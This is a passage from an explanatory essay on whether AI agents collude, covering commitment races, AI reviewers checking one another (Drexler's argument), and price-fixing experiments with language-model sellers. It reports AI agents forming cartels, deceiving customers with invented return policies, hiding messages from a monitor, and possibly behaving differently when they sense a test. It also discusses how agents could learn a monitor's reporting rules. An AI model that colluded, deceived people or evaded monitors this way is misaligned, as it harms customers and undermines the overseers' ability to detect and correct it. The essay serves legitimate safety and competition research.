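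Giving people a chance to intervene doesn't guarantee that they will prevent harm either. In 2003 the operators of an automated US missile defence system had one minute to override it. They trusted it, and it shot down a British plane, killing both people on board.

### The race to commit first

In bargaining, the side that commits first often gets the better deal. Suppose two AI agents must divide $100 between their owners. If neither commits, they split it equally. If only one commits to accepting at least $80, the other does best to take the remaining $20. If both commit to $80, they reach no deal and both get nothing.

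If each agent must choose without seeing the other's choice, each commits 60% of the time in the equilibrium where both behave alike. Committing and staying flexible then both earn $32 on average, so neither agent can do better by changing its behaviour. Both agents commit in 36% of negotiations, and all of these fail. If neither agent could commit, each owner would receive $50.

An agent that learns of its rival's commitment before making its own can only adapt to it. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit early, before it knows much about the other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's course material calls this the commitment race problem. AI agents could make such commitments moments after meeting, possibly before their owners know that a negotiation has begun. In the example, the owners lose only money, but if both sides have committed to carrying out threats, outsiders may suffer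 too.

A more flexible commitment could avoid the collision. An agent might commit to demanding $80 unless the other agent has also committed, in which case it would accept $50. But it would need to be able to read the other agent's commitment and trust what it reads. The water sellers face the same difficulty with each other's code.

### Who can check a commitment

AI systems may eventually be able to show each other commitments that people cannot check. Two agents could very quickly exchange their code and a proof of what it will do. One example in Critch and colleagues allows proofs of up to a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages. No customer would read a proof that long, but she could run a proof checker on it. Her greater obstacle is getting access, because the sellers have a reason to show their code to each other but none to show it to her.

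People also have advantages over AI agents. A developer can inspect an agent's messages, copy the agent and put the copies through the same situation a thousand times to see how often they undercut a partner or carry out a threat. Investigators can't test a human cartel member this way. Agents can't test people this way either, so it is hard for them to check people's promises. People can also change an agent, which weakens its commitments. Seller A can't count on B's agent to keep charging $3.00 if B's owner might replace it overnight.

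However, these powers mostly belong to the developer or operator, who may profit from the collusion. Tests also deter misconduct only if the agent cannot tell a test from the real situation, a weakness that Duclaux and colleagues identify in black-box testing generally.

If a company publishes an AI monitor's code so that auditors can examine it, the monitored agents may be able to read it too. They could then learn when the monitor will report them and when it will go along with them. This is a reason to give the code to auditors but keep it from the agents.

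### Commitments that need everyone's consent

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish unilateral commitments, which one agent can make alone, from multilateral commitments, which require the consent of several parties. They ask whether multilateral commitments, such as legal contracts, might favour cooperation over coercion, but they don't test this. There is a good reason to think so, because a firm wouldn't voluntarily agree to have its files locked until it pays $4,000, whereas an extortionist can impose those terms without the firm's consent.

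A cartel contract is a harder case for the conjecture. Suppose the two water sellers sign a contract requiring each to charge $3.00 or pay an $80 penalty for undercutting. If B charges $3.00, A would earn $150 − $80 = $70 by undercutting, compared with $100 by keeping to the contract. If B undercuts, A would lose $5 by undercutting too, compared with earning nothing at $3.00. Each seller therefore does best by keeping to the contract whatever the other does, even in a single round. Both sellers consent to the contract, but the customers who pay the higher price have no say in it.

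So the conjecture is plausible for threats against a counterparty, who could refuse to sign, but outsiders have no such protection. A better test of a commitment's safety would be whether everyone it could harm can veto it.

The two kinds of commitment can also overlap. Dafoe and colleagues point out that several unilateral commitments can together work like a multilateral one if each depends on the others. In their example, US states individually pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Two copies of CliqueBot work similarly. Each owner submits a program separately, but together the programs keep both sellers' prices at $3.00 without a signed contract that a regulator could find.

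Human cartels have trouble using contracts because a court that treats price fixing as illegal will not make a seller pay the penalty. They rely mainly on repeated dealings and on watching each other. Software that enforces agreements automatically could remove this weakness. If both water sellers put deposits into a smart contract, the software could collect the penalty without a court, although the sellers would still need a reliable way to report their prices to the software.

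## Theory: would capable AI systems find and join collusion by default?

Parties can use messages to propose a joint plan and commitments to hold each other to it, but someone has to think of the plan first. This is easy in the water market, where two sellers have only two possible prices and can easily see which is better. Most real opportunities are harder to find and require strategic problem-solving.

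Suppose each vending machine also sells juice, with the same costs and demand as water. With both drinks at the competitive price of $2.50, each seller earns $150 a day. The owners forbid their agents to discuss prices. An agent that plans well might notice that A could stop stocking juice if B stopped stocking water. Each would then be the only seller of one drink, charge $3.00 for it and earn $200 a day. Customers would pay $100 more a day in total, and neither agent would have broken the rule against discussing prices.

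To carry this out, A's agent has to predict what its partner will do. If A empties its juice shelf, B's agent might understand the offer and stop selling water in return, or it might just take A's juice customers. A's agent also has to predict how people will respond. Customers may walk away at $3.50, and an owner who would question a sudden rise of 50 cents may not notice increases of 5 cents a week for ten weeks.

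The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* lists several abilities of this kind, including modelling what others want and how they decide, computing approximate equilibria, judging which coalitions to join, and searching for Pareto improvements (changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off). A change that is a Pareto improvement for the people an agent counts can still harm others. Dividing up the drinks benefits the two sellers but leaves customers worse off.

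The list came out of a 2025 workshop, when the foundation considered agents built on language models "not very strategic or goal-oriented". It warned that an agent might look cooperative in a test only because it pursues its own goal badly. By the same reasoning, an agent that doesn't collude may just have missed the opportunity. GPT-5.6 Sol's broken $2.15 price floor suggests that some agents have since become more strategic.

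An agent that can find a collusive plan won't necessarily join it. Researchers disagree about whether highly capable systems would create the conditions that make collusion stable, or collude without them, even when people try to prevent it.

### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

Much of this disagreement is about a proposal to have AI systems check one another. Suppose a bank fears that the AI system writing its payment software will add a back door, a secret way to get in. The bank could ask other AI systems to review the code. A familiar objection is that if all these systems are far more capable than people and none is trustworthy, the reviewers will side with the system that wrote the code.

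Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, challenges the assumption that such systems must collude. He restated the argument in 2022 and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. It has four steps:

1. People can decide how many systems to build, what each one learns and what information reaches it.
2. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's actions. It is harder under the opposite conditions.
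3. Builders have ordinary practical reasons to want those opposite conditions.
4. Builders can therefore arrange systems so that collusion fails, and the group's answers can be more trustworthy than those of any single member.

The table applies the second and third steps to the bank's reviewers.

| Condition | Ordinary reason to want it | How it hinders collusion |
|---|---|---|
| Many reviewers | More chances to catch a mistake | Each extra participant might disclose the scheme |
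| One report is enough to expose the scheme | One critic may see what the rest missed | An agreement among most of them is worthless |
| Different training and opposed tasks | Different systems make different mistakes | They share fewer goals and predict each other less well |
| Few channels between reviewers | Fewer unwanted dependencies | They can't easily propose a plan |
| Separate decisions without memory | More consistent results | They can't reward or punish earlier conduct |
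| Only the information the task needs | Training focused on the task | They may not know who their partners are |

Drexler stresses that he can refute the view that collusion is inevitable by showing that some arrangements prevent it, so an arrangement that fails doesn't prove him wrong. He is right, but the bank needs to know whether its own arrangement will work, and his argument can't show that.

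His argument also concerns systems that answer questions, often one at a time. Agents that run businesses tend to meet few of the conditions in the table. There are only two water sellers, and they deal with each other every day, see each other's prices and can send emails. His argument could guide the design of a review team, but it gives little reason to expect competition among selling agents.

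### How much independence matters

Suppose each reviewer would disclose the back door with probability 5%, independently of the others. With n reviewers, the back door stays secret with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 60% for ten reviewers, 8% for fifty and 1% for ninety. A large enough group would therefore probably expose the back door even if each reviewer had only a small chance of disclosing it.

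If all the reviewers make the same decision, however, the back door stays secret with probability 95%, regardless of how many reviewers there are. An intermediate case is a team of copies of five different models, in which copies of the same model always make the same decision.

| Number of reviewers | All independent | Copies of five models | All decide alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 77% | 95% |
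| 50 | 8% | 77% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 77% | 95% |

Even occasional dependence between reviewers' decisions limits how much extra reviewers can help. Suppose something makes all the reviewers decide alike in 20% of cases, and they decide independently in the rest. With fifty reviewers, the secret stays hidden 25% of the time, and adding more reviewers can't reduce that below 19%.

Large teams also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly reports a back door in 5% of harmless programs, at least one of fifty independent reviewers will wrongly report one in 92% of those programs. The bank therefore needs reports it can check, such as ones that identify the lines of code an intruder would use.

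The bank can also reward reviewers for exposing the scheme. Suppose a successful scheme is worth V in total, the n participants split it equally, and a participant who reports it receives R. A scheme that anyone reports is worth nothing. If the others each keep quiet with probability 95%, keeping quiet pays better than reporting only if

(V/n) × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ > R.

With ten participants, the scheme has to be worth about 16 times the reward. With fifty, it has to be worth about 620 times the reward if the other 49 decide independently, but only about 53 times if they all decide alike.

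These percentages are invented. Experiments that give agents a chance to report cheating can supply real ones, but they also need to measure how closely the agents' decisions match.

### Shared training and reasoning about copies

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that agents trained in the same way might be able to collude or might fail together. Drexler accepts that copies of one system need special care. He says that, for some purposes, a bank should treat any number of copies as a single source of information, and that it should use different systems for roles that must check each other. This would move the bank from the last column of the table towards the first, but perhaps not all the way, because language models from different developers learn from much of the same text and so may not make independent decisions.

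Copies might also cooperate because each one reasons about the other. Suppose the two water sellers run on the same model, compete for a single day and can't communicate or read each other's code. A's agent might reason that B's agent will probably make the same choice as it does. If it expects this with probability p, charging $3.00 earns 100p dollars on average, because it earns nothing when B undercuts. Charging $2.50 earns 75p + 150(1 − p). The higher price is better if

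100p > 75p + 150(1 − p), or p > 6/7.

An agent that is at least 86% sure the other will make the same choice would therefore charge $3.00. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality in 1983, and philosophers usually call the theory behind it evidential decision theory. Its opponents reply that A's choice cannot cause B's, and that A earns more by charging $2.50 whatever B has decided. Under this causal reasoning, even two exact copies of an agent will both charge $2.50.

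*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* discusses superrationality as a way for similar agents to avoid conflict, but the same reasoning would work just as well for a cartel. It doesn't require the agents to exchange messages or interact again, so limiting their contact and memory wouldn't stop it.

*a common sense case for mutually misaligned agis allying*, an online essay about AI systems far more capable than people, extends this reasoning to systems that are not copies. It argues that there is only one true answer to which action best serves a goal in a given situation, so systems will reason more alike as they get better at reasoning. Each could then predict what the others will do by examining its own thinking, and they could conspire without communicating. People would be left out because they can't predict the systems this way, and the systems can't predict people as well as they can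 predict each other.

This claim is much harder to accept than the claim about copies. Good reasoners may agree on the facts and still want different things. As systems become better at predicting others, the others may also become harder to predict. In the water market, an 80% chance that the other agent will make the same choice isn't enough. Drexler adds that a highly capable system would infer that it is surrounded by systems unlike itself, some of them in opposing roles, and would see that joining a conspiracy is risky.

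He also proposes ways to make it harder for copies to coordinate. Builders can deny them a shared clock, so they can't time their actions together. Builders can also save a copy's state and run it from that point many times under different conditions, which makes it riskier for the copy to deceive the builders in any one run.

### Hidden commitments and better offers

The essay also argues that very capable systems could make agreements that people can't join. The systems might learn to verify one another's goals and then agree to build a successor that pursues a weighted mixture of them, so each would know roughly what it would get. People could join only if they could specify their own values precisely and check that the successor held them. But the systems would first have to solve a problem that human researchers haven't solved, and they would need access to one another's code, which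 builders could withhold.

Hidden messages are a less speculative danger. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues, described in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, one language model hid a message in innocent-looking text for another to decode, while an equally capable system watched for hidden content. GPT-4 got messages through undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. Success rates rose significantly when the communicating models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. Similarity between systems can therefore also weaken limits on contact between them, so a builder can't assume that the rows in the table of conditions are independent. Drexler would give systems fewer channels for hiding messages, and he treats training against hidden messages as an open question.

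Offering a system more for exposing the others might fail because the others could outbid the offer. The essay illustrates this with a story about a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The powers hate each other more than they hate the tribe, but they meet each other more often and understand each other better. By the time the tribe returns for an answer to its offer, the rival power has learned of it and made a better one. AI systems could do the same to people if they negotiate with each other faster than with people. They might also have far more to offer. If a successful conspiracy would control most of the world's resources, it could easily be worth more than 620 times any reward people could promise.

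The story is a good warning about agents that exchange messages online all day. It is less relevant to the bank's reviewers, because the bank can prevent any contact between them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, argues that it is hubris to expect people to make twenty systems much smarter than themselves betray each other when the systems would all gain by cooperating. He says they may find a strategy that nobody thought of. He grants that some possible set of such systems would fail to cooperate, but questions whether current training methods can produce it. He thinks people might manage to keep weaker systems from cooperating, but asks how those systems could protect anyone from the stronger ones that come later.

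Drexler replies that systems with narrow tasks and limited time could still be excellent at engineering, planning and testing defences, and that people could use them to prepare before stronger systems arrive. The two now disagree about which systems training can produce and whether systems that people can keep apart would be capable enough to help, not about whether collusion is logically inevitable. Neither question has a theoretical answer, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* found very few investigations of how well safety schemes based on several AI systems withstand collusion.

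### When no bargain is needed

All of these arguments assume the systems have some reason to compete. Agents whose goals are compatible from the start have none, so they don't have to find or enforce a bargain. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls such agents jointly misaligned if people don't want them to cooperate.

Suppose the bank gives its coding agent and its reviewing agent one point each for every program that passes review. The reviewer gains a point by approving a faulty program and nothing by rejecting it, so it needs no promise from the coder and has no reason to betray the coder. Blocking their messages, erasing their memories or making their promises worthless would not change the reviewer's incentive to approve faulty programs.

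The bank could instead give the reviewer two points for each fault it finds that the bank confirms, and none for approvals. The coder would then have to offer the reviewer something not to report faults, and the obstacles to collusion would start to matter. Drexler's opposed tasks are meant to achieve this. The scoring works only if it shapes what the reviewer pursues. Two systems given opposite scores could still have picked up the same unwanted goal in earlier training, and would then have no reason to expose each other.

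Joint misalignment can also arise from what a human expects. An AI overseer rewarded when people accept its reports may do best by reporting what they expect, even if the agent it watches did something else. Both systems then benefit from the false report without having agreed on it.

### Whether broad gains in cooperative skill are beneficial

Dafoe and colleagues offer three arguments for their hypothesis that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm. First, cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect that the benefits will often outweigh. Second, gains in cooperative skill add up, whereas gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when both sides make them, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. Third, large cooperative groups seem to have done better in history than small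 parasitic ones, as when single cells joined into organisms and tribes joined into states.

The water market is a single counterexample to the first argument. Suppose 10 of the 100 customers value a bottle at $2.80 and stop buying when the price rises from $2.50 to $3.00. The sellers' joint profit rises from $150 to $180 a day. The 90 remaining customers pay $45 more in total, and the other 10 lose the $3 of benefit they got from buying at $2.50. Customers therefore lose $48 a day while sellers gain $30. Dafoe and colleagues claim only that benefits often dominate when the gains in skill are widely shared, which allows for such cases.

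Their second argument depends even more on that condition. Under the Elo system, which rates chess players by their results, two equally rated players can each expect to score 50% against the other. If both improve by 200 points, their expected scores stay the same. If only one does, that player's expected score rises to 76%. Dafoe and colleagues make a case for gains on both sides, but it is uncertain whether people will keep pace with AI systems at persuasion, commitment and planning. A new model can improve every selling agent's negotiating skills within days without making customers any better at negotiating.

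The historical argument has a similar gap. Colonial powers were large cooperative structures too, and rival ones sometimes worked together against the people they colonised. We can infer little from their success about whether those people benefited.

People could keep pace by using AI systems of their own. A customer's assistant could compare prices, notice that two sellers always change their prices together and warn her about a misleading comparison. That would make her dealings with sellers somewhat more even, provided the assistant acts in her interest. If it runs on the same model as the sellers' agents, it may miss the same things they do.

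## Experiments in simulated markets

Researchers put AI sellers in simulated markets and observe what prices they reach, because theory can't settle how often such sellers would collude. In the usual experiment, two sellers set prices over hundreds or thousands of rounds. A formula determines how much each of them sells, and both see the results before setting their next price. They can't send each other messages.

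### The standard market and the profit index

Many of these studies use a market from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2020). Each unit costs the seller $1.00. If the two sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the share of customers who buy from the first is

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1).

The 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. The products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them, as it would in the water market. With 100 customers, the formula gives these results:

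| Both sellers charge | Customers who buy | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| $1.47 (one-round Nash price) | 94 | $22.30 |
| $1.80 | 82 | $32.66 |
| $1.92 (monopoly price) | 73 | $33.75 |

A seller at the monopoly price could earn about $41 in one round by charging $1.66 while its rival stayed at $1.92.

Researchers often place an outcome between the two extremes with a profit index:

Δ = (profit − Nash profit) / (monopoly profit − Nash profit).

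At $1.80 the index is (32.66 − 22.30) / (33.75 − 22.30), or about 0.9, so the sellers have captured about 90% of what they could gain from perfect collusion. An index of 0 means ordinary competition, and a negative index means the sellers earn less than they would under competition.

### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues' sellers used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table of values. Each value estimates the present and future profit from charging a certain price after a certain pair of prices in the previous round. After every round, the program revises the value for the choice it has just made:

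new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit this round + δ × best value in the next situation).

Here α sets how fast the program revises its estimates, and δ is the discount factor. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimated value, but it sometimes tries another at random, less often as time passes.

These sellers reached prices above the competitive level, though nobody had programmed them to cooperate. To find out why prices stayed high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price, and the other retaliated. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) describes how prices then gradually returned to their earlier level. The retaliation looks like the punishment that keeps two patient water sellers at $3.00.

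Economists disagree about whether the threat of punishment is what keeps prices high. If the threat makes undercutting unprofitable, each program is doing as well as it can against the other; if not, the programs have failed to find a better strategy. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tests this by switching off learning and examining the strategies the programs had learned. Cutting the price for one round was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which agrees with the 2020 result. But when the test allowed any sequence of prices, the best alternative strategy earned 17.5% more on average. This suggests that prices stay high because neither program tries the more profitable strategy.

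Results from a newer learning method are more mixed. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in 36% of simulations. In the others, a seller could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by deviating, so there was little gain for it to discover. Some evidence also suggests that Q-learning programs respond to the incentive to undercut. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, they lowered their prices when demand was temporarily high, which is when that incentive is strongest, and kept them relatively high when demand was low. Theory predicts that colluding firms will do the same, and it isn't obvious why programs that had merely failed to learn would.

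Customers pay the same price whether or not sellers are colluding. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that high prices are harmful whatever strategy produces them, but also notes that recent work warns against equating high prices with collusion. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that Q-learning sellers can stay at high prices without any punishment, so a regulator who looks only for punishment would miss them. The cause of high prices matters for predicting whether they will last as algorithms improve. Better algorithms should find profitable price cuts that poor ones overlook, but they would not gain by abandoning prices that a real threat supports.

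These programs were also slow to learn. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, follow the 2020 study in treating learning as complete once a program's preferred prices have stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. A shop that changed its prices daily would need 274 years to complete that many rounds. Frick's algorithms can reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds, or about five weeks at one price a minute. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) rated the 2020 result as weak positive evidence, and *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* found no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. A language model doesn't need this training, because its training data already includes a great deal of text about how markets work.

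### Language models and the wording of their instructions

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the sellers. Each round, the model received its cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, and its own sales and profits. It also received the notes it had written in the previous round, since it had no other memory. It then wrote new notes and set a price.

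Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that a shop owner could write without intending collusion. Both made long-run profit the top priority and told the model to explore different strategies. The "profitability" prompt also told the model not to do anything to undermine profitability, while the "undercutting" prompt added that pricing below a competitor usually leads to more sales.

Fish and colleagues ran each prompt 21 times, for 300 rounds each time. With both prompts, prices ended above the Nash price. They were much higher with the profitability prompt, sometimes exceeding the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was $1.69 and each seller earned about $28.60 a round, which is an index of 0.55. When asked whether a lower price sells more, models with the profitability prompt consistently said yes, so the difference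 didn't come from what the models knew.

One possible explanation, based on the notes, is that the sellers were trying to avoid price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their plans mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to early rounds of finished runs and replaced a seller's plans with a warning about price wars. The seller then charged 3.9 cents more on average than it had before. Substituting a plan to undercut lowered the price by 3.8 cents. Each change is about 5% of the monopoly markup. The replacement also erased the seller's other notes, which could have affected prices too, but this is unlikely to explain why the two plans moved prices in opposite directions.

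It is less clear that the rival would have punished a price cut severely. With the profitability prompt, if a rival cut its price by 10 cents, a seller cut its own by about 1 cent in the next round. If the rival kept its price down, the pattern implies a total response of about 2 cents. Fish and colleagues call this consistent with rewards and punishments, but the punishment is very mild. A seller that permanently dropped from the monopoly price to $1.66 would earn about $39 a round against such a rival, up from $34. The models might react more strongly to a large cut than to the ones in these records. If they don't, GPT-4 was keeping its price up to avoid a price war, even though its rival would have cut its own price only slightly.

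Fish and colleagues also tried to make the sellers less patient by changing the undercutting prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Theory suggests this should weaken collusion, but the average price fell only from $1.689 to $1.685, and the plans mentioned price wars more often. Perhaps mentioning the future at all made the models consider it more.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profitability prompt and GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and prices averaged $1.79. So the result isn't peculiar to GPT-4, though this prompt is the one that leads to higher prices. When they asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it assured them that it would not, so an owner who wanted to avoid collusion would learn little by asking.

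### When the sellers differ

Two copies of one model with the same instructions are probably a favourable case for collusion, so Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers one feature at a time. Most of their sellers ran on a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds, then repeated some tests five times each with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The instructions gave "patient" sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and "short-sighted" sellers a discount factor of 0.

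| Two sellers | Average price, DeepSeek-R1 | Average price, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | $2.31 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | $2.00 |
| Both patient, but one can't see the other's prices | $1.58 | $2.09 |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | $1.05 |
| Both patient, with an instruction to avoid collusion | Not tested | $1.04 |

The DeepSeek results closely match the theory that collusion is weaker if one seller doesn't care about later punishment or can't see that its rival has cheated. The results also suggest why Fish and colleagues' instruction had no effect on prices. It stated only a mild preference for early profit, whereas the short-sighted DeepSeek sellers were told to ignore the future completely.

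GPT-5-mini moved in the same directions, but its results look more like bad pricing than a successful cartel. At $2.31, only 36 of 100 customers would buy anything, and each seller would earn about $24, an index of 0.14. Customers paid far more than under competition or went without, and the sellers gained almost nothing.

The same doubt applies to the most encouraging result, which came from instructing the sellers to avoid collusion. The instruction lowered the price to $1.04, far below the competitive level, at which each seller would earn about $2 a round. Two short-sighted sellers charged nearly the same price without the instruction, although either could have more than tripled its profit by raising its price to about $1.33. The instruction clearly changed the patient sellers' behavior, but a firm would be unlikely to keep an instruction that cost it nine-tenths of its competitive profit.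 Keppo and colleagues also point out that outsiders may be unable to verify that a firm uses one. In the market where one seller couldn't see the other's prices, the same instruction led to a price of $1.44, close to the competitive level.

Collusion was harder between different kinds of software. When a DeepSeek seller faced a trained Q-learning program, prices never settled, and they ended 2% above the Nash price if the program had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. The language model tried to hold its price steady to encourage cooperation, but the program kept jumping between prices. A difference in size between two language models had little effect. The 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter version still reached $1.78, with the larger leading and the smaller following, though they took 458 rounds instead of 195.

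Keppo and colleagues also conclude that adding sellers breaks up collusion. Theory supports this, since a larger cartel needs more patient members, as the condition δ ≥ 1 − 1/n shows. But they compare every price with the Nash price for two sellers, and that price falls as sellers join the market. Solving the demand formula for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

| Patient DeepSeek sellers | Price reached | Nash price for that number | Price above Nash |
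|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers settled on $2.00, exactly the price that a monopolist with three products would choose, although it is also an obvious round number. Larger groups were slower to settle. Four sellers needed 542 rounds, and five never reached a stable price. But the experiment doesn't show that five sellers compete normally, because even the lowest price among them in the final round was on average 15% above the competitive level, not the 3% that Keppo and colleagues report.

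### What the sellers can see

*How language model agents reshape price competition* varies the software around the model. Some sellers chose a price every round after reading the full record of past prices, including their rival's. Others saw only a summary of their own results and chose a set of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 or 50 rounds. An owner might prefer the second setup simply because it costs less, as it makes fewer calls to the model.

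In a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer, sellers with the full record kept prices so high that customers received 15% of the gains from trade. When the sellers worked from summaries, customers received 95%.

A series of tests in the standard market separated the causes. When the model could see the full record, prices stayed near the monopoly level whether it named one price or a set of them. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the record each roughly halved the gap between the sellers' prices and the Nash price. With all the changes together, prices were only 13% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Each version ran five times and the runs varied widely, so these effect sizes are rough, but what the model sees appears to matter much more than how it states its price.

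Hiding prices doesn't always protect customers, though. In one run, a seller with the full record competed against one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The first seller repeatedly returned to a high price, and the second learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much. The average price was lower than when both could see everything, but it stayed well above the competitive level. The seller with less information took 71% of the profits late in the run.

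A high-priced seller can also be exploited. A seller with the full record took about 200 rounds to give up its high price when a conventional learning program stayed one or two price steps below it, and the program earned 71% of the total profit. This supports the suspicion that language models are slow to punish cheating, at least when it is slight.

The sellers that worked from summaries earned 71 to 72% of the profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them. An owner could therefore have a good reason, unrelated to collusion, to adopt a language model. The risk for customers may come later, when rivals adopt one too.

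### Markets in which sellers can talk

The sellers in the experiments so far could communicate only through prices. In theory, sellers who can also send messages should find it easier to agree on a price, because they can propose one directly. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tests this in markets where buyers and sellers both name prices. Sellers tended to collude more when they could communicate directly. Their tendency to collude also depended on the model and on whether an authority figure watched them or pressed them for results.

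*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Each trade took place at the midpoint between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. The agents had instructions to maximise profit and a chat channel with no stated purpose. In many games, sellers agreed on minimum prices or took turns to win the best trade. OpenAI's o3 model then read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4, with eleven other models in between.

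The messages are convincing evidence that these models will propose a cartel without any hint to do so. The percentages are harder to trust because a single model, itself one of the thirteen tested, judged the results. They also measure what agents said and did rather than how much buyers lost. The prompt told each agent that it was only an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, so an agent could reasonably conclude that it wasn't responsible for checking legality.

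Some of the highest "illegality" scores went to agreements between a seller and a buyer, made after the organisers had stopped sellers from talking to each other. In one case, the seller would ask 14 and the buyer would bid 50, so that they traded at 32. This would be ordinary bargaining outside an auction, but here the extreme offers helped the pair match ahead of everyone else, so the possible victims were the other traders. In a sellers' cartel the victims are the buyers, and the score does not distinguish between the two kinds of agreement.

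Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* describes a study that Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School carried out with Andon Labs. Twenty commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2, each ran a simulated vending machine business for a simulated year. They started with $500 and a few snacks, found suppliers, negotiated wholesale prices and answered complaints. Some worked alone, and others shared a market in groups of four and could email their rivals. Their instructions were to maximise profit, and neither encouraged nor prohibited misconduct.

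In one market, three agents formed a cartel and named it the Bay Street Triumvirate. The cartel broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a declaration of war. As theory predicts, the agents were still tempted to cheat even though they could talk to each other.

The agents also mistreated their own customers. Some deceived customers to avoid giving refunds, which required no collusion with other agents. They claimed that defects were normal variation in the product, or invented company policies against returns. Other requests were simply ignored. The simulation charged agents for the text they generated, so thinking about a complaint cost money. In the reasoning logs, agents went from weighing requests carefully to dismissing most of them, often without reading them properly. Soltes describes the misconduct as deliberate, which fits inventing a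 policy better than neglecting a complaint, although a customer who is owed money loses it either way.

### How far the results carry over to real markets

Researchers can change one sentence or hide one price in a simulated market and run it again, which nobody can do with a real market. This makes simulations good for finding causes, but they are much worse for showing how common collusion would be among real businesses.

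The instructions in these experiments put profit first. Fish and colleagues told their agents in capital letters that profit was the top priority, and the vending agents had no rule against price fixing. A business might also tell its agent to obey the law, keep its customers and protect its reputation. Small changes in wording moved prices a lot, so results from a few prompts can't show how agents would behave under the instructions that thousands of firms would write. They do show that agents can set high prices even when their owner has no bad intentions.

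The demand formula is simple as well. The same customers return every round with the same tastes, however badly a seller treated them before, and no new competitor enters when profits are high. Fish and colleagues found similar results when demand varied at random and when one product was better than the other, but these settings were still simpler than a real shop. Real customers who are refused a refund can also dispute the card payment or warn their friends. If the simulation leaves out these consequences, an agent told to maximise profit has more reason to refuse refunds than a real business would.

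Language models may also have been trained on papers about the experiment. Published papers have used the standard market with the same costs and demand since 2020, so a model might have memorized its competitive and monopoly prices. Fish and colleagues multiplied prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, which makes memorized figures less useful. A model could still have learned that sellers in such markets do well by avoiding price wars. Keppo and colleagues deliberately leave open whether their sellers arrived at high prices through reasoning or from training data, because customers pay the same in both cases. The difference still matters for prediction, since memorized advice might not help a model in an unfamiliar market.

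Finally, a model might recognise that it is being tested. A vending business that starts with $500 and lasts exactly a year resembles a game, and a model that thinks it is playing a game may fix prices without believing that it is hurting anyone. A model that suspects its developer is watching might instead behave better than it would in a real shop. Comparing prices between two prompts can't show which of these happened, because the model may have had the same suspicion under both.

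## Experiments in which agents share a task under a human rule

AI sellers in a simulated market can harm customers while doing what their owner asked. Other experiments study harm to the person who gives the instructions. Researchers give agents a shared task and a rule about how to do it, then see whether the agents break the rule together. A breach is easier to establish than a price above the competitive level, because researchers can check the record of what the agents did and don't have to calculate what they would have done under competition.

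### Approving work without seeing the evidence

In *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had pairs of agents check each other's work. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment with one model and reanalysed the published records for the other models.

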